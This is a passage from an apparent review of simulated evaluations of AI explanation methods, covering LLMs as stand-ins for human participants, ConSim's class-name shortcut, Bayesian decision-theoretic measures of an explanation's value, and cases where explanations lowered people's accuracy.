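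Results were least reliable for model improvement. In the original study, 70 healthcare professionals edited training data to make a model more accurate. They did best with a dashboard that combined information about the data with explanations of the model. Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.8 Opus matched the human order perfectly in teaching and reliance but scored −0.5 on model improvement. Only five of the 14 models had a confidence interval entirely above zero.

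Each LLM had five attempts to improve the model, with feedback from only 116 patient records, so one record changed the accuracy by almost a percentage point. Kenny and colleagues had an LLM review 420 of the fourth attempts. It found misreadings of the supplied numbers or settings in 21% of them and poor use of earlier feedback in 16%. But attempts with these mistakes set a new best score nearly as often as the others, so the mistakes don't explain much of the failure.

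Kenny and colleagues also give a condition under which a simulator must rank two explanations in the same order as people. Let h₁ and h₂ be the average human scores with the two explanations, and let e₁ and e₂ be the simulator's errors, meaning its average score minus the human one. The order stays the same if

|e₁ − e₂| < |h₁ − h₂|

A simulator can be far too accurate overall and still rank two explanations correctly, as long as its errors with the two differ by less than the human scores do. This is simple algebra, so it applies to SimEvals as well. In the 2022 counterfactual study, the agents scored 30.3 points above people with LIME, 23.5 with SHAP and 11.7 with no explanation. Between LIME and SHAP, the errors differ by 6.8 points and the human scores by 28.0, so the order is preserved. Between SHAP and no explanation, the errors differ by 11.8 points and the human scores by only 7.2,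 and the order flips. Agents did better with SHAP than without it, while people did worse. That human difference was not significant, so the flip may not be a real mistake.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a difference in errors in the same direction as the human gap only widens the gap. Researchers can't check the condition in advance because it requires the human scores, but they can measure the gap between the simulator's two scores. The order can reverse only if the difference in errors is larger than that gap. The agents scored 35 points higher with LIME than with SHAP, so reversing that order would take a difference in errors of more than 35 points. Reversing their preference for SHAP over no explanation would take only a little more than 4.6 points. Kenny and colleagues found a related pattern across 26 pairs of conditions: the larger the human difference, the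 more LLMs reproduced its direction (a correlation of 0.54).

### Answers that bypass the explanation

An LLM's prior knowledge is a particular problem when it has to predict the output of a text classifier. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) proposed a protocol for this task to test concept-based explanations, which describe a model's internal activity through concepts such as "dentistry". The LLM first reads a description of the task, then studies examples of the classifier's predictions, and finally predicts its output for new texts. Explanations may be included in the first two phases but not the last, where they could give away the answer. Running 24,560 experimental settings with GPT-4o mini cost about $7.

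*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) replicated ConSim's broad ranking of methods and extended the protocol to feature scores and written rationales. Concept explanations raised the scores of three of the four LLMs by only about one to three points, and feature scores and rationales helped them less or not at all. The fourth LLM, Llama-3.1-8B, tended to do worse with explanations.

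The team suspected that the LLMs were mostly classifying the texts themselves. As in the original protocol, they had chosen texts so that the classifier misclassified half of them, so an LLM that classified every text correctly would match it only 50% of the time. LLMs that knew only the task and the class names classified more than 90% of film reviews correctly but matched the classifier on only 45–53%. Across all the datasets, an LLM's predictions with different prompts, with or without explanations, agreed 77–90% of the time. Explicitly telling the LLMs to reproduce the classifier's output generally lowered their scores.

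The content of the explanations also seemed to matter little. In one task, the classifier sorted biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons. One method's main concept for dentists was a list of words such as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth". Another method offered "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against the person being a dentist. The LLM scored 71.2% with either method's explanations. Explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. Poché and colleagues consider these results consistent with a shortcut, but they don't claim that the LLMs never used the explanations.

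To address this, ConSim replaces the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so the LLM has to work out what each label stands for from the examples and explanations. To test this approach, Poché and colleagues invented an explanation that consists only of the hidden class name, such as "surgeon" for "Class_0", and contains no information about how the classifier works. It scored about the same as no explanation when the class names were visible, but when they were hidden it beat the best real method by 2.2 points and no explanation by 13.8. Hiding the names therefore favours explanations that reveal them. Removing the names from the explanations would not fully solve the problem, because synonyms and related words also reveal the class.

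Poché and colleagues recommend including such a leaking explanation as a baseline to see whether real methods do better. They also advise using several LLMs and reporting each one separately, repeating the experiment often enough to get stable estimates, and giving effect sizes as well as significance. The test should include many of the classifier's mistakes, because knowing the right answer doesn't help in those cases. The task should be new or difficult enough that an LLM can't easily solve it from prior knowledge.

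Their LLMs had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so the results may not hold for larger models. A more capable model might be better at imitating a classifier whose answers differ from its own, but it would also be better at classifying the texts itself. The reliance task that Kenny and colleagues left out of their main analysis suggests that the second effect is real, since it also used biographies and their much larger models did well on it without any advice.

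## What the agent's accuracy measures

### Limits the authors state

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues list several reasons why an explanation may help an agent more, or less, than it helps people. One is that the agent does not account for whether an explanation is faithful to the base model. Suppose a faulty method reversed the sign of every feature weight. People who trusted the signs would be misled, but an agent would learn from the labelled examples to correct for the reversal and would be as accurate as before. Chen and colleagues therefore advise researchers to check that candidate explanations also score well on proxy metrics, especially faithfulness and stability.

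An explanation's complexity can also make the agent's accuracy differ from people's. A longer explanation can contain more information, so an agent with enough training data may do better with it, while people tend to do worse. Chen and colleagues advise discounting the agent's score when an explanation is complex, but they give no rule for how much. Confusing displays and cognitive biases can also lower people's accuracy but not the agent's. Chen and colleagues kept the interface of their own studies plain, and they leave it to later research to determine which cognitive factors matter and how to measure them in a given explanation.

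The agent could also fail with an explanation that people would use well, because people still learn much better than machines in some domains. Chen and colleagues suggest that people could define strategies for the agent to follow, which would make its reasoning more like human reasoning.

Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) did something close to this for forward simulation in *CoAX*. They asked 20 students to think aloud while using feature scores, and turned the students' strategies into computer models with imperfect memory. Students who saw signed scores all added up the evidence for each answer. With unsigned scores, which show how much a feature matters but not in which direction, students used several strategies, and some gave up on the explanation. The same happened among 335 online participants, where between 22% and 35% of sessions with unsigned scores, depending on the dataset, best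 matched a strategy that ignores the explanation.

With signed scores, the strategy models' fit corresponds to a typical probability of 73% for the answers people gave, compared with 56% to 65% for three standard machine learning models. But the strategy models have more adjustable parameters, and two of the three standard models did better on a measure that penalises this. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) extended the approach to decision-tree rules and counterfactual tasks. With data from 340 participants, their model fitted people's answers better than the standard ones on both measures. However, researchers need human data to find the strategies and set the parameters, which reduces the saving that makes a SimEval attractive.

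### Highlights that made decisions worse

People can also be wrong about whether an explanation has helped them. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023), including two of the SimEvals authors, studied this in *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*. They wanted to help conference organisers match submitted papers to reviewers, and built a simpler task to test on online workers. The 271 participants read a short summary and chose which of three news articles it described. A language model supplied a similarity score for each article. In 12 of the 16 questions, all three articles covered the same topic, and the highest score belonged to the right article only a third of the time, no better than guessing.

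One group saw only the articles and scores, while the other groups also saw highlights in the text. One of these groups saw highlights from SHAP, which marked the words that raised or lowered the similarity score. Another saw highlights from BERTSum, a summariser that picks out key sentences. The last two groups saw highlights designed for the task, which marked the sentences most similar to each sentence of the summary.

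Without highlights, participants got 46.6% of the hard questions right. Accuracy was 35.2% with SHAP (p = 0.0016) and 36.7% with BERTSum (p = 0.0056), but 58.6% with the better of the two task-specific methods (p = 0.003). Yet most participants in every group with highlights said the highlights helped.

Kim and colleagues point out that SHAP shows what the model treats as important, which may not be what a person needs for the task. On the hard questions, SHAP explained scores that weren't worth following. Nobody ran a SimEval on this task, so it is unclear whether an agent would have rejected SHAP. Even if it had, the SimEval probably wouldn't have shown that SHAP could lower people's accuracy, which fell 11 points below their baseline. A well-trained agent can learn to ignore useless highlights, so its accuracy would stay close to its own baseline.

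### The ideal decision-maker

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) values an explanation by how much it could improve the decisions of someone who used all the available information perfectly. A decision problem has an unknown state s, possible actions a, and a utility u(a, s) for each combination. In one example, a physician decides whether to order a biopsy. The utility is 1 if the biopsy finds disease, 0 if there is no disease to find, and 0.5 if the physician does not order one.

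Their benchmark is an ideal Bayesian agent, a hypothetical decision-maker who knows exactly how often each signal v (everything available before the decision) occurs with each state. This agent works out the probability of each state given v and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Its average score is

R(V) = E[ maxₐ E[u(a, s) | v] ]

where the outer average is over the signals. In the biopsy example, the ideal agent orders the procedure whenever the probability of disease is above 0.5. Nobody with the same signals can do better on average, so R(V) is an upper bound for people and machines alike.

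Now suppose that the signals are the input x and the model's prediction ŷ, and that a researcher adds an explanation z computed from these two alone. Once x and ŷ are known, z is fixed, so learning it cannot change the probability of any state:

p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ)

The ideal agent has the same beliefs with or without the explanation, so it takes the same action and gets the same score. The model's prediction is also redundant if the agent already has all of the model's inputs. Guo and colleagues prove this using a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell about when one source of information is at least as useful as another. They conclude that anyone who expects such an explanation to help people is assuming that people don't extract all the information in the input.

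### One base model or many

The theorem suggests that an agent's gain means different things in different use cases, though Guo and colleagues do not apply it to individual SimEvals.

In forward simulation and fraud detection, there is a single base model, so the explanation depends only on the record. (LIME's random sampling adds noise but no information about the answer.) An ideal agent would therefore gain nothing from the explanation. When a real agent does gain, the explanation has made the answer easier to learn from a limited number of examples. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues report that in forward simulation the agent without explanations improved from 82.3% with 16 training examples to 88.7% with 1,000, while the agent with LIME reached 94.2% with 16. With unlimited data and a flexible enough architecture, the agent without explanations would reach 100%, because the record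 determines the base model's output. The measured benefit therefore depends on the agent and the amount of training data as well as on the explanation, and what is easier for a neural network to learn may not be easier for a person.

In the counterfactual reasoning and data bugs use cases, each observation has its own base model, which neither the agent nor the participant knows. The explanation depends on that model, so the theorem's premise fails and the explanation can add information. For instance, an agent without explanations could not learn to distinguish the two furniture items with identical measurements and prices, however much it trained. LIME's advantage in that use case therefore comes at least partly from information the agent could not have learned without an explanation.

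Fraud analysts and doctors usually work with one model for a long time, which resembles the first situation. But someone new to a model doesn't yet know how it behaves, even if it never changes. An explanation can give that person information about the model, and should become less useful as they gain experience with it.

### Three measures of value

Guo and colleagues compare the ideal agent with real people using three measures. Here R(X) is the ideal agent's score with the input, R(∅) is its score with no signals, and R(H) is its score when it knows only the decision a person made about each case without the explanation.

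| Measure | Definition | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | R(X) − R(∅) | Shows how much anyone could gain from information about the individual case |
| Human-complementary value | R(X) − R(H) | Shows how much of this people's own decisions leave unused |
| Behavioural value | People's average score with the explanation minus their score without it | Shows what the explanation changes in practice |

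The theoretic value doesn't depend on the explanation. If it is small, the decision leaves little room for improvement and no explanation is worth testing. In the biopsy example, with chest X-rays as the input, it was about 0.12, or a quarter of the score available without looking at the X-rays. To compare explanations, Guo and colleagues also calculate how much of this value the ideal agent could get from each one alone.

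The second measure covers what a SimEval leaves out, which is how much an explanation adds to the information people's own decisions already reflect. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. With one exception, the explanations added almost nothing by this measure, and in the experiment they changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. An agent that has to learn to read reviews from scratch might benefit from highlighted words that a fluent reader doesn't need. The experiment's results were already known, so the reanalysis didn't test whether the measure can predict them.

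Guo and colleagues also tried their framework on a model audit. They trained two language models on online comments, one with toxic comments and one without. Another language model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for the human auditor. It was given a text, a trained model's continuation of it and an explanation, and had to decide whether that model had been trained on toxic comments. The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity down into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable pattern in the text. Each explanation described one to five of the most important features.

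For the ideal agent, the value of the explanation increased up to three features and then levelled off. With three features, the explanation alone provided nearly all the available value. The gains in the simulated auditor's accuracy were 0.00, 0.00, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 for explanations with one to five features, so even the longest added only four percentage points. Guo and colleagues conclude that the auditor left much of the available information unused and that training might help. A trained SimEval agent might have scored closer to the ideal, and so would not have revealed this problem.

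But the small gain is weak evidence about people. Qwen had no practice examples and had to judge whether the model was toxic or harmful, which isn't quite the same as judging what its training data contained. The theorem's premise also seems to fail in this audit. Guo and colleagues assigned the two models to the texts at random, so the text alone cannot identify the model, but a description of the model's internal activity might.

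### Information people already have

Guo and colleagues also criticise SimEvals directly. They argue that measuring an explanation's value in isolation understates its potential, because a signal that reveals little about the answer can still prompt people to make better use of what they already know. Their example is a statement of the model's overall accuracy, which is the same for every case. A doctor who learns that a model is unreliable may give more weight to their own examination of the patient.

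*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) reports an experiment in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They were right 51.1% of the time without help, 61.9% when they saw the model's verdict, and 74.6% when they also read that the model was about 87% accurate. An agent could have learned nothing from the accuracy statement because it was identical for every review, so a SimEval would have found no benefit from it, even though it raised people's accuracy by almost 13 points.

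But participants did better with the statement because they followed the model more often, and the model was much better at the task than they were. Guo and colleagues describe the benefit differently, but participants had little knowledge of their own to draw on, since their unaided judgements were close to chance. Lai and Tan found that people followed the model more even when the statement gave its accuracy as only 50%. In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis, even randomly placed highlights improved accuracy by 7 points, compared with 10 for genuine ones. A researcher might reasonably want to reject random highlights, because they would also encourage people to follow a bad model.

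The phrase "in isolation" also doesn't quite fit SimEvals. The agent receives the data together with the explanation, so it can learn to use the explanation to tell which parts of the data matter. It has no knowledge from outside the study materials, such as a doctor's impression of a patient or an analyst's experience with a merchant. The criticism is strongest for tasks that depend on such knowledge.

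### Two kinds of filter error

Chen and colleagues could reply that SimEvals are only a filter, and Chen and Talwalkar add that SimEvals are not designed to mimic human decision-making. This is a good answer for one kind of error, in which SimEvals pass an explanation that people can't use because it is too complex, poorly displayed or redundant with what they know. The human study will probably expose the error, though some time and money will be wasted.

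If a SimEval rejects an explanation that would have helped people, no human study follows to reveal the error. Such rejections assume that an explanation can help only if it contains information about the answer, and the accuracy statement is a counterexample to that assumption.

An agent's accuracy can also understate how useful an explanation is if the agent has too little training data. In the *CoAX* study, Rawshan and colleagues trained standard machine learning models on 10 examples, the same number people practised on in each session. With signed feature scores for census records, all the models did worse than people. They probably had too few examples to learn to add up the scores, which people could do from the start. More training data would reduce this risk, but it would not help with the accuracy statement, which is the same in every question. A SimEval cannot detect a benefit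 from information that never changes, so researchers have to test it on people.
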